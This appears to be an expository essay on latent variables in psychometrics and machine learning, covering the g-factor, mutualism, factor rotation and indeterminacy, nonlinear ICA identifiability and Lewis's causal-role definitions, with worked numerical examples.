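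Borsboom and colleagues argue that the claim "if Einstein had been less intelligent, he would have scored lower on an IQ test" is actually a comparison between people. By their account, the data show that the score would have been lower if the psychologist had tested someone else, with a lower position on the latent variable, instead of Einstein. Similarly, we agree that Einstein would have failed the test if he had had the intelligence of a fruit fly, but only because we know how people differ from fruit flies. We learn nothing from this about how Einstein's mind worked.

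They also describe how Einstein might continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, keeps them in working memory and tries out rules. He notices that each number is the sum of the two before it, and writes down 13. This account includes perception, memory and insight, but no further step at which intelligence comes in. If "intelligence" were shorthand for how well these steps go, it would be shorthand for different things in different people. For example, John may fail a question because he cannot remember a series of patterns, while Peter, who is equally intelligent, fails it because he cannot rotate shapes in his mind.

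For height, differences within one person and differences between people lie on the same scale and have the same consequences. If Einstein had been taller, he could have reached the upper shelves in the library, just as a taller person could, and we could test this by giving him platform shoes. Borsboom and colleagues argue that nobody has shown the same equivalence for intelligence and that the standard model does not assume it, though they do not claim it is impossible.

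Differences between people can easily follow a different pattern from differences within one person. Suppose practiced typists are faster and more accurate than beginners, but every typist makes more mistakes when she speeds up. Speed and accuracy are then positively correlated across typists but negatively correlated within each typist. If a typist used a factor model of the differences across typists to decide how to make fewer mistakes, she would wrongly conclude that she should type faster.

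Simulations by the psychologist Peter Molenaar and his colleagues, described by Borsboom and colleagues, show how misleading a good fit can be here. Each simulated person followed a different model over time, with one latent variable for one person, two for another, and so on. When the researchers fitted a model to the differences between people's scores at one moment, one or two latent variables were enough for an excellent fit, even though most of the individuals had a different structure. A study of differences between people therefore can't rule out that the structure of intelligence also varies from person to person, though the simulations don't show that it does.

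Borsboom and colleagues therefore sort psychological variables by what happens within each person. For a *locally homogeneous* variable, the same structure describes changes within each person and differences between people, which may be true of moods and arousal. For a *locally heterogeneous* variable, the structure differs from person to person. Distress, for example, might vary along one dimension in some people and several in others. A *locally irrelevant* variable hardly changes within a person, so it explains differences between people but not what happens within any one of them. Psychologists can find out which kind a variable is by measuring the same person many times, although for a very stable trait they would have to study the mental processes behind the person's answers instead. In 2003, Borsboom and colleagues found it "slightly embarrassing" that nobody could say with confidence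 which kind intelligence or personality traits were.

### Weinberger's objection

In *If Intelligence is a Cause, It is a Within-Subjects Cause* (2015), the philosopher Naftali Weinberger argues against the idea of a cause that operates only between people. He relies on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation, in which X is a cause of Y if an intervention on X would change Y. According to the summary of his argument in *What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2015), a variable that is a cause in a population must be a cause in some part of it, and ultimately in at least one person. Anyone who says that variation in g causes variation in IQ scores therefore has to accept that, for at least one person, changing their intelligence would change their scores.

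Arithmetic makes this plausible. If an intervention raises the average score of a hundred people by five points, it must raise the score of at least one of them. Likewise, smoking could not raise the rate of lung cancer in a population without causing it in at least one person.

Borsboom replies that smoking is a fact about one person, whereas a position on a latent variable is not. Saying that John's g is 1, on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, only means that he is above about 84% of the population. We could therefore reduce his g to 0 either by changing John or by changing the population, for example by adding people until the average has risen by one unit and the spread is the same as before. John's position would then be (1 − 1)/1 = 0. His test score would fall too, if it is also measured relative to the population. Borsboom compares this to the 2014 Tour de France,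 which Vincenzo Nibali won. Nibali would not have worn the yellow jersey if he had finished second, but he could have finished second without cycling any differently, because someone else might have been faster.

The reply shows that a causal reading without any change inside John is consistent, but not that it explains much. John still answers the same 40 questions correctly after the population changes. His relative score falls only because the newcomers have higher scores as well as higher g, and the causal claim was supposed to explain why people with higher g have higher scores. Borsboom does not find the reading "desirable, plausible, or sensible" either. He points out that people who look for genes for intelligence, or study the effect of antidepressants on depression, are hardly interested in rankings alone. He and Weinberger therefore disagree less than it first appears. Weinberger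 shows what researchers usually need when they call a trait a cause, and Borsboom shows that the model alone does not supply it.

### A general factor without a common cause

Mental abilities may be correlated without having a common cause. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) proposes that they are correlated because they help each other develop. For example, a child with a better short-term memory learns better strategies, and these make her memory more efficient. The paper calls this *mutualism*, a term from ecology. Similarly, if lakes with clearer water also have more kinds of fish and plants, the reason could be that the parts of a lake affect each other, rather than that lakes have a general quality that produces all of this.

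Ecologists use equations for the growth of interacting species, and van der Maas and colleagues adapt them to abilities:

dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i x_i (Σ_j M_ij x_j)/K_i.

Here x_i is a person's level of ability i and a_i is how fast it grows. K_i is the limit that the ability would reach without any help, which might depend on the brain systems it uses. M_ij is how much ability j helps ability i, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. The first term describes growth that slows down as the ability approaches its limit, and the second adds the help. Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero. Dividing by a_i x_i and multiplying by K_i then gives

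x_i = K_i + Σ_j M_ij x_j.

An adult's ability is its own limit plus the help it receives from the others.

If two abilities each have a limit of 3, and M is 0.5 in both directions, both abilities end up at 6, because 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 6. Someone whose first limit is 6 instead reaches 10 on the first ability and 8 on the second, because 6 + 0.5 × 8 = 10 and 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 8. She is better at both although only one of her limits is higher. If the two limits vary independently across people, with equal variance, the adult abilities have a correlation of 0.8.

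Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with sixteen abilities. The limits were independent of one another and every M was 0.05. The abilities still correlated with each other at about 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted the data well, with high loadings for all sixteen. The results were nearly the same in a second simulation without mutual help, where the limits were correlated at 0.5, as they would be if a common cause affected them all. Correlations also remained positive on the whole when some abilities hindered others. When abilities helped each other more within four groups than across them, the analysis found four correlated factors, which is closer to what real intelligence tests show.

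In the first simulation, the sum of a person's sixteen limits predicts all her abilities and almost satisfies local independence, since the correlation between any two abilities is only about −0.07 among people with the same sum. But the sum is a total, like socioeconomic status, rather than a common cause. One person may have a high total because of her memory and another because of his facility with language, and the total didn't make either limit high. Van der Maas and colleagues accept g as an index of overall performance, as long as nobody takes it for a single underlying capacity.

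An older explanation of this kind, which van der Maas and colleagues trace to Edward Thorndike and Godfrey Thomson, is that every test draws on many small, independent mental processes, and tests are correlated because they share some of them. If two tests each add up six such processes and have three in common, their correlation is 0.5. If psychologists could measure each process separately, the correlations would disappear under this theory but remain under mutualism, in which the processes themselves become correlated during development.

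### Evidence that would tell them apart

Correlations from a single test session are poor evidence for choosing between the mutualism model and the one-factor model, because some versions of the two imply exactly the same correlations. Intervening on one ability would be more informative, for the same reason as imposing an answer in the contentment survey. Van Bork and colleagues point out that the change should spread to the other abilities only if the abilities affect each other. In the mutualism model with sixteen abilities, a program that permanently raised one ability by six points would eventually raise each of the others by one point.

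Such an experiment is hard to interpret. An effect on other abilities that is six times smaller than the effect on the trained one is easy to miss, especially if it takes years to appear. The abilities may also help each other only in childhood. For example, short-term memory may be essential for learning a skill but play no part once the skill is automatic. Training adults would then have little effect on other abilities even if mutualism were true. A positive result can also be ambiguous, because the program might have raised general intelligence directly. The result counts against the common cause only if the program acted directly on the trained ability alone.

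Van der Maas and colleagues say that the best way to refute mutualism would be to find a single variable that correlates perfectly with g. Researchers have examined brain size, the speed of nerve signals and many other candidates, but by 2006 they had not agreed on a single cause. Strong correlations between abilities in infancy would also be a problem for the model, which assumes that abilities start out independent. So would infant scores that predict adult intelligence, because in the equation for x_i the final level depends on the limits and not on the starting level. A 1949 study found almost no correlation between test results in the first three years of life and results at 18. This fits the model but is weak evidence, because tests for babies measure rather different things from tests for adults.

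Following the same people over time gives a more direct comparison of the two theories. If general intelligence (g) drives development, abilities grow because g grows, as Hofman, Kievit and colleagues (2024) explain in *A comparison of latent variable (g-Factor) and mutualistic network models*, which compares the theories in children learning mathematics. If mutualism is correct, a high level of one ability should be followed by faster growth in another. *The emergence of cognitive abilities in adolescence* (MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, 2017) describes a test of this prediction in which 785 people aged 14 to 24 solved abstract puzzles and defined words on two occasions about a year and a half apart. Those who were better at the puzzles improved their vocabulary faster, and those with larger vocabularies improved faster at the puzzles. Mutualism fitted these changes better than the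 other explanations the researchers compared.

This supports mutualism, but the study did not intervene on either ability. Better schooling, for example, could have led to both a large vocabulary and faster progress with puzzles. The study also covered only two abilities over a short period, so it cannot show that mutualism accounts for all the correlations Spearman wanted to explain. Van der Maas and colleagues think a full explanation may need elements of mutualism, shared processes and a few especially important abilities, in which case g would be partly a cause and partly a summary.

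## What observed data leave open about a latent variable

Suppose that hidden common causes produced a school's test results, and that a factor model describes them correctly. Even with unlimited results from the same tests, many different sets of factors would fit equally well, and nobody could calculate exactly where a pupil stands on even a known factor. Researchers might also be unable to tell whether pupils differ by degree or belong to distinct types. When hidden causes affect the observations in a nonlinear way, researchers can't recover them at all without further assumptions.

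### Rotating the factors

When a model has several factors, each test has a loading on each of them. Statisticians put the loadings in a matrix, Λ, with one row per test and one column per factor. If the factors are standardized and uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on each factor, summed over the factors. These sums are the off-diagonal entries of ΛΛᵀ, where Λᵀ is Λ with rows and columns swapped.

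The table describes six tests in two ways. In the first, pupils differ in verbal and numerical ability. In the second, they differ in general ability and in how much better they are with words than with numbers.

| Test | Verbal | Numerical | General | Leaning toward words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Reading | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Spelling | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
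| Arithmetic | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Algebra | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.56 | −0.58 |
| Geometry | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.52 | −0.36 |

The first description implies a correlation of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.15 between vocabulary and arithmetic. The second implies the same correlation, 0.70 × 0.50 − 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.15. The other fourteen correlations are also the same under both descriptions.

The second set of loadings is ΛT, where T is the matrix with rows (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8). For example, the general loading of vocabulary is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.70. T is *orthogonal*, which means that TTᵀ is the identity matrix and drops out of any product. Therefore

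(ΛT)(ΛT)ᵀ = ΛTTᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ.

Any other orthogonal matrix also leaves the correlations unchanged, so there are infinitely many such descriptions. Statisticians call moving between them *rotation*, although T here also flips one of the axes. A pupil who is one unit above average in verbal ability and average in numerical ability is, in the other description, 0.8 units above average in general ability and leans toward words by 0.6. Both descriptions predict a vocabulary result 0.8 above average. A psychologist can't find out from these correlations whether there is a general ability or only two separate ones.

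Researchers usually choose a rotation that is easy to interpret. Bottazzi Schenone, Iannaccio and colleagues (2026), in *An Integrated Framework for Assessing Interpretability in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, trace this practice to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who looked for *simple structure*, in which each test has a few large loadings and the rest are near zero. The popular varimax method picks the rotation in which the squared loadings within each column vary most. In the example, these variances add up to 0.13 across the two columns for the verbal and numerical factors and 0.02 for the other pair, so varimax picks the verbal and numerical factors. But both pairs fit equally well, so this result is evidence for separate abilities only if there is an independent reason to expect each test to depend mainly on one of them.

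A researcher can also fix some loadings at zero before she fits the model. If she lets the two factors correlate, two well-placed zeros are enough to prevent rotation. For example, if she assumes that vocabulary doesn't depend on numerical ability and that arithmetic doesn't depend on verbal ability, she gets a third description of the same six tests. Its factors correlate at 0.26, and it fits perfectly too. She can't test these two zeros against the data, because they only select one of the rotations.

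Further zeros can be tested against the data. If she sets all six small loadings to zero, the model fails. Verbal ability would then be the only thing connecting vocabulary and spelling to the other tests, so whichever of the two correlates more strongly with reading should also correlate more strongly with arithmetic. But vocabulary correlates more strongly with reading (0.57 against 0.44), and spelling with arithmetic (0.20 against 0.15). Bottazzi Schenone and colleagues note that forcing loadings toward zero makes factors easier to interpret but can reduce how much variance they explain.

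Rotation is only a problem for researchers who rely on correlations alone or assume normally distributed factors. Plotted on a graph, two independent, standardized normal factors form a round cloud of points that looks the same after any rotation. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain why other distributions are more informative. Suppose that verbal and numerical ability are independent and that each is either 1 or −1 with equal probability, so the points form the corners of a square. Let general ability be 0.8 times verbal plus 0.6 times numerical ability, and leaning be 0.6 times verbal minus 0.8 times numerical ability. Every pupil with a general ability of 1.4 then has a leaning of −0.2, while all other pupils have different leanings. The rotated factors are therefore uncorrelated but not independent, so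 a researcher who requires independence can rule them out.

*Independent component analysis* (ICA) is based on this idea. A sum of independent variables is usually closer to a normal distribution than the variables are, so ICA looks for the combinations of observed variables that are furthest from normal. It can identify the components up to their order, sign and scale if at most one of them is normal. The basic method also assumes no noise and as many components as observed variables. These assumptions fit recordings of several people talking at once better than they fit exam marks.

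### Where a pupil stands on a known factor

In a model with one factor, a rotation can only reverse the factor's sign. But even a psychologist who knows every loading exactly can't calculate a pupil's value of η from the test results, and many different variables could serve as η. This is called *factor indeterminacy*. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) traces the discovery to Edwin Wilson, who pointed out in a review of Spearman's 1927 book that more than one variable could serve as general intelligence.

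For a pupil who takes four tests, the model has four equations, X_i = λ_i η + ε_i, and five unknowns, η and the four errors, so the test results don't determine η. Testing more pupils doesn't help, because each one adds four equations and five unknowns.

The psychologist can still make a best estimate, η̂. It is a weighted sum of the results in which tests with less error count more. Before she sees any results, the variance of η is 1. Each test adds λ²/(1 − λ²), the variance due to the factor divided by the variance due to error, to the inverse of this variance. If s is the sum of these ratios,

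s = Σ λ_i²/(1 − λ_i²),

the variance that remains after all the tests is 1/(1 + s). The squared correlation between the estimate and the factor is therefore

ρ² = 1 − 1/(1 + s) = s/(1 + s).

With four loadings of 0.7, s is 4 × 0.49/0.51 = 3.84 and ρ² is about 0.79. The estimate is 0.283 times the sum of the four standardized results.

She can turn this estimate into a variable that satisfies the model exactly. Let d be a random number from a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, drawn separately for each pupil and unrelated to the results, and define

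η′ = η̂ + 0.45 d,

where 0.45 is the square root of 1 − ρ². The variance of η′ is 0.79 + 0.21 = 1, as the model requires. Its covariance with each test is 0.283 × (1 + 3 × 0.49) = 0.70, which is the correct loading. The new error for each test is what remains of the result after subtracting 0.7 η′. The covariance between two such errors is 0.49 − 0.49 − 0.49 + 0.49 = 0, and they are uncorrelated with η′ too.

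The variable η″ = η̂ − 0.45 d is an equally valid factor. The correlation between η′ and η″ is ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1, or 0.59, the lowest possible between two valid factors. A pupil who is one unit above average on all four tests has an estimate η̂ of 1.13. If her d is 1, she scores 1.59 on η′ and 0.68 on η″.

| Indicators | s | ρ² | Minimum correlation between two valid factors |
|---|---|---|---|
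| Four, loading 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.28 | −0.43 |
| Four, loading 0.7 | 3.84 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Spearman's six measures | 18.3 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Twenty, loading 0.7 | 19.2 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Spearman's six measures determine the factor as well as twenty typical tests do because one of them, Classics, has a loading of 0.955 and contributes more than half of s. With only four measures, each with a loading of about 0.45, ρ² is 0.5, and two factors that both fit the data can be uncorrelated.

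Treating the estimate η̂ as the factor doesn't solve the problem. Although η̂ has a definite value for each pupil, it violates the model. With four loadings of 0.7, its variance is 0.79 instead of the required 1, and its covariance with the residuals is 0.14 instead of the required 0. The variables η′ and η″ satisfy the model, but they depend on an arbitrary choice of d.

This choice also affects how the factor relates to other variables. If height is normally distributed and unrelated to the test results, standardized height can serve as d. One valid factor then has a correlation of 0.45 with height, and the other −0.45. A psychologist therefore can't determine from the four tests and the model whether tall pupils are more intelligent.

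### The dispute over indeterminacy

In the 1930s, the mathematician Henry Piaggio separated Spearman's factor into a part that the tests determine and an arbitrary part, and showed that the arbitrary part vanishes as the number of tests grows without limit. Louis Guttman later extended the analysis to several correlated factors and proposed the minimum correlation as a measure of how much of a factor the tests leave undetermined. Peeters reports that the subject attracted little attention in the 1960s and psychologists revived it in the 1970s.

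In the 1980s, the statistician David Bartholomew argued that psychologists had mistaken ordinary uncertainty for a deeper problem. In his view, η is a random variable, and the test results give its *posterior distribution*, which is how probable each value is given those results. For the pupil who was one unit above average on all four tests, this distribution has a mean of 1.13 and a standard deviation of 0.45, so there is a 95% probability that her value lies between 0.24 and 2.02. In this view, a psychologist who reports that range has reported everything that can be learned about her value from the results. In a 1996 article, Michael Maraun sided with the opposing camp, which starts from the fact that infinitely many variables satisfy the model. Commentators on the article disagreed sharply.

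The two camps agree on the arithmetic. Bartholomew's posterior variance is 1 − ρ² = 0.21, and Guttman's minimum correlation is 1 − 2 × 0.21, or 0.59 if the variance isn't rounded first. They disagree about whether there is a single variable to be uncertain about. If one particular property of the pupils caused their results, Bartholomew's range is a sensible estimate of where a pupil stands on it. But if "intelligence" means only "whatever variable satisfies this model", many variables fit, and a range of probable values doesn't select one of them. Peeters makes a related objection. He agrees with Bartholomew that psychologists should report their uncertainty, but points out that the most probable values still don't have the properties the model assigns to the factor.

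### What more indicators can settle

Peeters proves that indeterminacy disappears in the limit as the number of indicators grows. The proof covers models with several factors, including models where some errors are correlated. In the limit, the estimate converges on the factor, the estimate's variance reaches the required value, and all valid factors become indistinguishable. The estimate converges on the factor even if the data are not normally distributed.

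The proof requires that, as indicators are added, each factor keeps a fixed share of them and their loadings don't shrink toward zero relative to the errors. Suppose the first question on a test has a loading of 0.7, and the ratio of factor variance to error variance halves with each further question. Then s stays below 2 × 0.96 = 1.92, and ρ² stays below 0.66 even with a million questions. If every loading is 0.7 instead, about 200 questions raise the minimum correlation to 0.99. Peeters concludes that factor models may be a poor fit for traditional questionnaires and are better suited to data with hundreds or thousands of measurements per case.

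He also argues that if a factor model describes how the data arose and the estimate succeeds, researchers are justified in treating the factor as real. This goes too far if the only evidence is a good fit and a precise estimate. A one-factor model also fitted the sixteen abilities that van der Maas and colleagues simulated without a common cause. The abilities' correlations of about 0.5 correspond to loadings of 0.71, a ρ² of about 0.94 and a minimum correlation of 0.88. The tests therefore determine the factor quite precisely even though it is only a total.

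Peeters also links indeterminacy to *posterior collapse*, a problem in machine learning that can occur in variational autoencoders. A *variational autoencoder* is a neural network that learns to describe data, such as images, with a short list of latent variables. Its designers assume a distribution for these variables in advance, the *prior*, which is usually normal. The network's encoder estimates a posterior distribution for each image, and its decoder produces an image from values of the latent variables. Sometimes the encoder learns to return the prior for every image, so the latent variables carry no information about the image.

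The factor model is a simple version of such a network, and its posterior has an exact formula. With four loadings of 0.1, s is 0.04, so the posterior variance is 0.96 and the posterior mean stays close to 0. The posterior is therefore almost the same as the prior, which has variance 1 and mean 0. Other researchers have blamed posterior collapse on the training objective, poor optimization, or decoders flexible enough to ignore the latent variables. Peeters thinks it reflects factor indeterminacy. His argument shows that collapse can happen without any of these problems, when the data contain too little information about the latent variables. It doesn't show that this is the usual cause, because a badly trained network could also ignore latent variables that the data determine well.

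Peeters expects the problem to get worse in models with several layers of latent variables, because each layer serves as the indicators for the layer above and usually has fewer variables than the layer below. If three factors are the only indicators of a higher factor and each has a loading of 0.7, two valid versions of the higher factor can have a correlation as low as 0.48, even if the values of the three lower factors are known exactly. He therefore suggests using a single layer of latent causes and calculating any higher layers from it, as one calculates a total.

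### Types, degrees and tossed coins

A different model may also fit the data equally well. A *latent profile* model is the counterpart of a latent class model for continuous scores, and in it each type of person has its own average scores. Suppose a school has two types of pupil in equal numbers. On test i, one type averages λ_i above the school's mean and the other averages λ_i below it, and results vary independently within each type. The covariance between two tests i and j is then λ_i λ_j, exactly as in the one-factor model. Two types of pupil would therefore explain Spearman's fifteen correlations as well as general intelligence does.

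Borsboom and colleagues cite a general result that a model with p types can produce the same means, variances and covariances as a model with p − 1 continuous factors. The averages of two types lie on a line, which one factor can describe, and the averages of three types lie in a plane, which takes two factors. The covariances used to support the Big Five personality factors are therefore equally consistent with six types of person.

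The full distribution of scores can sometimes tell the two apart. If there were two types of pupil, results in Classics would form two clusters, centred 0.955 above and below the mean, with a standard deviation of only 0.30 within each. Music has a loading of 0.655, so if each cluster were normally distributed, the two would overlap so much that a graph of the results would have a single peak. Factor analysis uses only the covariances, so it would miss both patterns.

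A good fit doesn't require any differences between people either. The coin tosses that Borsboom and colleagues cite fitted the *Rasch model*, the simplest item response model. If everyone has the same ability and every coin's difficulty equals that ability, the model correctly treats the tosses as independent, each with a 50% chance of heads.

The scores still vary by luck, so among 1,000 people who each toss ten coins, about 55 will get eight or more heads. If a psychologist sets the difficulties to zero and estimates ability from the tosses alone, someone with exactly eight heads gets an estimate of ln(8/2) = 1.39, which corresponds to an 80% chance of heads. A second round would reveal the mistake, because this person's expected score would still be five heads. The psychologist could also check whether the estimates vary more than luck would explain, which a test of fit alone doesn't show.

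As the contentment survey showed, local independence alone excludes very little. Borsboom and colleagues cite a theorem by Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti that three yes-or-no variables have a latent variable that makes them locally independent whenever they have a joint distribution. Any survey that asks everyone three such questions meets this condition. The latent variable can be membership in one of eight classes, one for each possible pattern of answers. Everyone in a class gives the same answers, so the answers are trivially independent within it. A one-factor model can still fail, as it did for Spearman's Latin and French exercises, because it allows only one factor and assumes that every indicator depends on it linearly.

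### When the mixing is nonlinear

Many hidden causes affect the observed data nonlinearly. For example, the pixels of a photograph depend on an object's position and the brightness of the light, but not as a weighted sum. Researchers would like a neural network to recover such quantities from the images alone, with a separate coordinate for each, which they call *disentanglement*. A natural approach is to look for independent components, as in linear ICA, but let the network use any smooth, reversible function.

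Hyvärinen and colleagues credit Georges Darmois with showing in 1952 why independence alone does not identify the hidden causes of observed data. For example, people's heights and weights are correlated, but a researcher could replace each weight with the person's weight percentile among people of the same height. At every height, a tenth of people are in the bottom tenth for that height, so the percentile is independent of height. The researcher might conclude that the two hidden causes are height and relative weight. Another researcher could start with weight and calculate each person's height percentile among people of the same weight, or start with some combination of height and weight. Each would find two independent components that together recover the original data exactly.

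*The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) explains that one can continue in the same way with more variables, replacing each new variable with its percentile among cases that match on all the earlier ones. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999) proved in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function can be anything. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out that finding independent components is therefore no longer the same as finding the original causes.

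*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) shows that a rival solution can mix all the true causes together while keeping their distribution the same. Suppose that position and brightness are independent and evenly distributed between 0 and 1. The table shows each step for two images that differ only in brightness. The second step replaces each value with the point at the same percentile of a standard normal distribution, and the third applies the matrix T from the six tests.

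| Step | First image | Same position, brighter |
|---|---|---|
| True position and brightness | 0.84, 0.50 | 0.84, 0.84 |
| Convert each to a normal scale | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Rotate with T | 0.8, 0.6 | 1.4, −0.2 |
| Convert each back to the 0–1 scale | 0.79, 0.73 | 0.92, 0.42 |

Changing brightness alone has changed both new variables. The new variables are still independent and evenly distributed between 0 and 1, because rotation doesn't change the distribution of independent standard normal variables. A rival model can draw values for the new variables, reverse the steps to get a position and a brightness, and produce the image. This model generates the same images as the original, with the same frequencies. Images alone therefore can't show which model is correct, and if a learning method's coordinates match one model's variables, they mix the other's. Linear ICA could rule out a simple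 rotation of position and brightness, because they aren't normally distributed, but it can't rule out this change, because the conversions before and after the rotation make it nonlinear.

The theorem covers arbitrary data, and real images may have more structure. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) says that a method might naturally settle on the true causes in practice. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods based on variational autoencoders, on seven sets of images whose true factors they knew. They scored how well the models had separated the factors. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and settings together explained 59%, and the rest depended on the random numbers used in training.

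Some models scored well, but Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to recognize them without knowing the true factors. They also tried reusing settings that had worked well elsewhere. When both the images and the scoring method were different, these settings matched or beat a randomly chosen model in only 55% of trials. The study tested methods from 2018 on simple images, so later methods may do better. Any successful method still needs assumptions that favor the true causes over the alternatives.

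### What additional information restores

One solution is to observe how the images vary under different known conditions. Suppose the images come from several places, and the researcher knows which image comes from where. Let a and b be position and brightness on the normal scale. The rival variables are then 0.8a + 0.6b and 0.6a − 0.8b, and their covariance is

0.48 Var(a) − 0.48 Var(b).

In a place where both variances are 1, this covariance is zero and the rival variables look independent. In a place where objects are more spread out, so that Var(a) is 4, the covariance is 1.44 and the researcher can reject them. If both variances had risen to 4, the covariance would still be zero and she could not reject them. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) proves more generally that a known variable, such as the place, can make the components identifiable,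 up to a reversible change of scale for each, if it affects their distributions strongly and in sufficiently different ways.

Hyvärinen and colleagues outline a proof for a simple case. The probability density of an image x depends on its hidden components s_i and on how much the mixing function stretches or compresses the space around them. The stretching is the same in every place, so it cancels when one compares place t with a reference place 0:

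log p_t(x) − log p_0(x) = Σ c_ti q_i(s_i) + constant.

Here q_i is a fixed function of one component and c_ti is the difference in its weight between the two places. With more places than components and enough variety in the weights, any rival model's functions must be linear combinations of the true ones. Linear ICA can then separate them. If only the variances change between places, q_i is the square of the component, so the researcher learns how far the light is from average but not whether it is brighter or dimmer.

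The order of observations in time can provide the same kind of information. If an object moves slowly while the light flickers at random, its current position predicts its next position, but the current brightness doesn't predict the next brightness. If successive positions have a correlation of 0.9, the covariance between the first rival variable and the next value of the second is 0.48 × (0.9 − 0) = 0.43. Truly independent components would have zero covariance at any delay.

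The alternative is to restrict how the hidden causes can affect the observations. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) gives conditions under which researchers can recover the hidden causes without such an additional variable. One is sparsity, which means that each hidden cause affects only some of the observations. It is hard to choose a restriction that excludes the rival models but not the true one. For example, Hyvärinen and colleagues show that if the mixing function may rotate small regions of the space but never stretch them, it can't be nonlinear. A rival that breaks the restriction may also produce exactly the same observations, so a researcher needs some other reason to believe that the restriction holds.

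Joshi and colleagues apply these impossibility results to the activations of language models. An engineer who records every activation is in the same position as the researcher with the images, and nobody has shown that the latents of an SAE are the only possible solution. Either interventions on the hidden causes or naturally varied data can provide the missing variation. If every cheerful text in the engineer's collection is about sport and every gloomy one is about politics, she can't separate sentiment from topic without texts in which one changes and the other doesn't.

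## Defining a latent variable by its causal role, and testing the role

A psychologist with the results of four tests can add a suitable random number to her best estimate of a factor and get another variable that satisfies the factor model exactly. But if she draws the number after the pupils have handed in their tests, it can't have influenced their answers. A definition that mentions causes can therefore exclude variables that the model's equations allow. The philosopher David Lewis, building on an idea of Frank Ramsey's, worked out how to write such definitions. Researchers can also test the claims in these definitions, even if nobody can observe the variable.

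### Ramsey's and Lewis's definitions

*Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis, 1972) introduces the method with a detective story. A detective tells his listeners that X, Y and Z plotted to murder Mr. Body, Y set a time bomb in the attic, X fired three shots into the study, and so on. The listeners have never heard of X, Y and Z, but they understand him because the names stand for whoever did these things. If they learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, they have to conclude that X is Plum.

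To define a scientific term in the same way, one writes the theory that introduces it as a single sentence and replaces the term with a variable. For life satisfaction, the result could be:

*There is exactly one thing x such that people's circumstances change x, x produces each of their answers to the five questions, and x affects their later health.*

"Life satisfaction" then names this x. If T[x] is short for the conditions in the sentence, life satisfaction is the x such that T[x].

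Ramsey had noticed that a theory keeps all its predictions when "there is something that" replaces the new term. A psychologist could predict people's answers and their health without using the words "life satisfaction". Rudolf Carnap used this to separate a theory's claim about the world, that at least one thing satisfies T, from the meaning of its term. He took the meaning to be that if anything satisfies T, the term names such a thing. Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, objected that this doesn't settle which thing the term names if several satisfy T, so he required that exactly one thing satisfy T.

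The rest of the sentence must use words people already understand, but these need not describe observations. "Change", "produce" and "affect" are allowed, and they must keep their ordinary meaning. Otherwise almost anything could satisfy the definition, which is roughly the objection the mathematician Max Newman raised to purely structural definitions. Lewis gave a similar answer to John Winnie, who had proved that no theory is true of only one set of things. In Winnie's proof, words such as "bigger than" can change meaning when they apply to unobserved things, and Lewis saw no reason to allow that.

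The method also works for variables that affect each other. If life satisfaction makes people optimistic and optimism makes them satisfied, defining each by the other would be circular. Lewis would define both at once, as the two things that affect each other and have the other causes and effects the theory specifies, just as the detective introduces all three murderers together.

### The role and what fills it

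The *causal role* of life satisfaction is what the definition describes, and its *occupant* is whatever fits the description. Lewis's main interest was in the relation between mind and brain, and he thought that science could discover the occupants of mental roles. Applied to life satisfaction, his argument is:

- Life satisfaction is the occupant of this causal role, by definition.
- A certain brain state is the occupant of this causal role, as physiologists have discovered.
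- Therefore, life satisfaction is that brain state.

The second premise is hypothetical here. If it were true, the conclusion would follow logically, so nobody would have to adopt it merely to make science simpler. Lewis also allowed that different states might fill the same role in different species, or even in different people. Evidence that something fills the role of life satisfaction is therefore not evidence about what it is made of, or that it is the same thing in everyone.

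The role describes what a state typically does, so a person who lies on the questionnaire can still be dissatisfied with her life, even though her dissatisfaction doesn't produce the usual answers. *Reduction of Mind* (Lewis, 1994) allows that people can have mental states that they hide completely, or that they cannot show because they are paralyzed.

If nothing comes close to filling the role, the term names nothing. This happened to "phlogiston", chemists' former name for a substance they thought burning things released. Such a term still has a meaning, because we know what it would have named if the theory had been true. But a statement such as "Jane's life satisfaction is high" would be false if nothing filled its role, even if Jane answered every question with a 7.

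Lewis allows an imperfect fit. If the detective says that Y went to the attic at 11:17 when Y really went at 11:37, his story is true of nobody, but the names still refer to the people of whom it is nearly true. For everyday mental terms, Lewis suggests a definition that requires only most of the common beliefs about a state to be true of it. By that standard, something that produces four of the five answers could still be life satisfaction.

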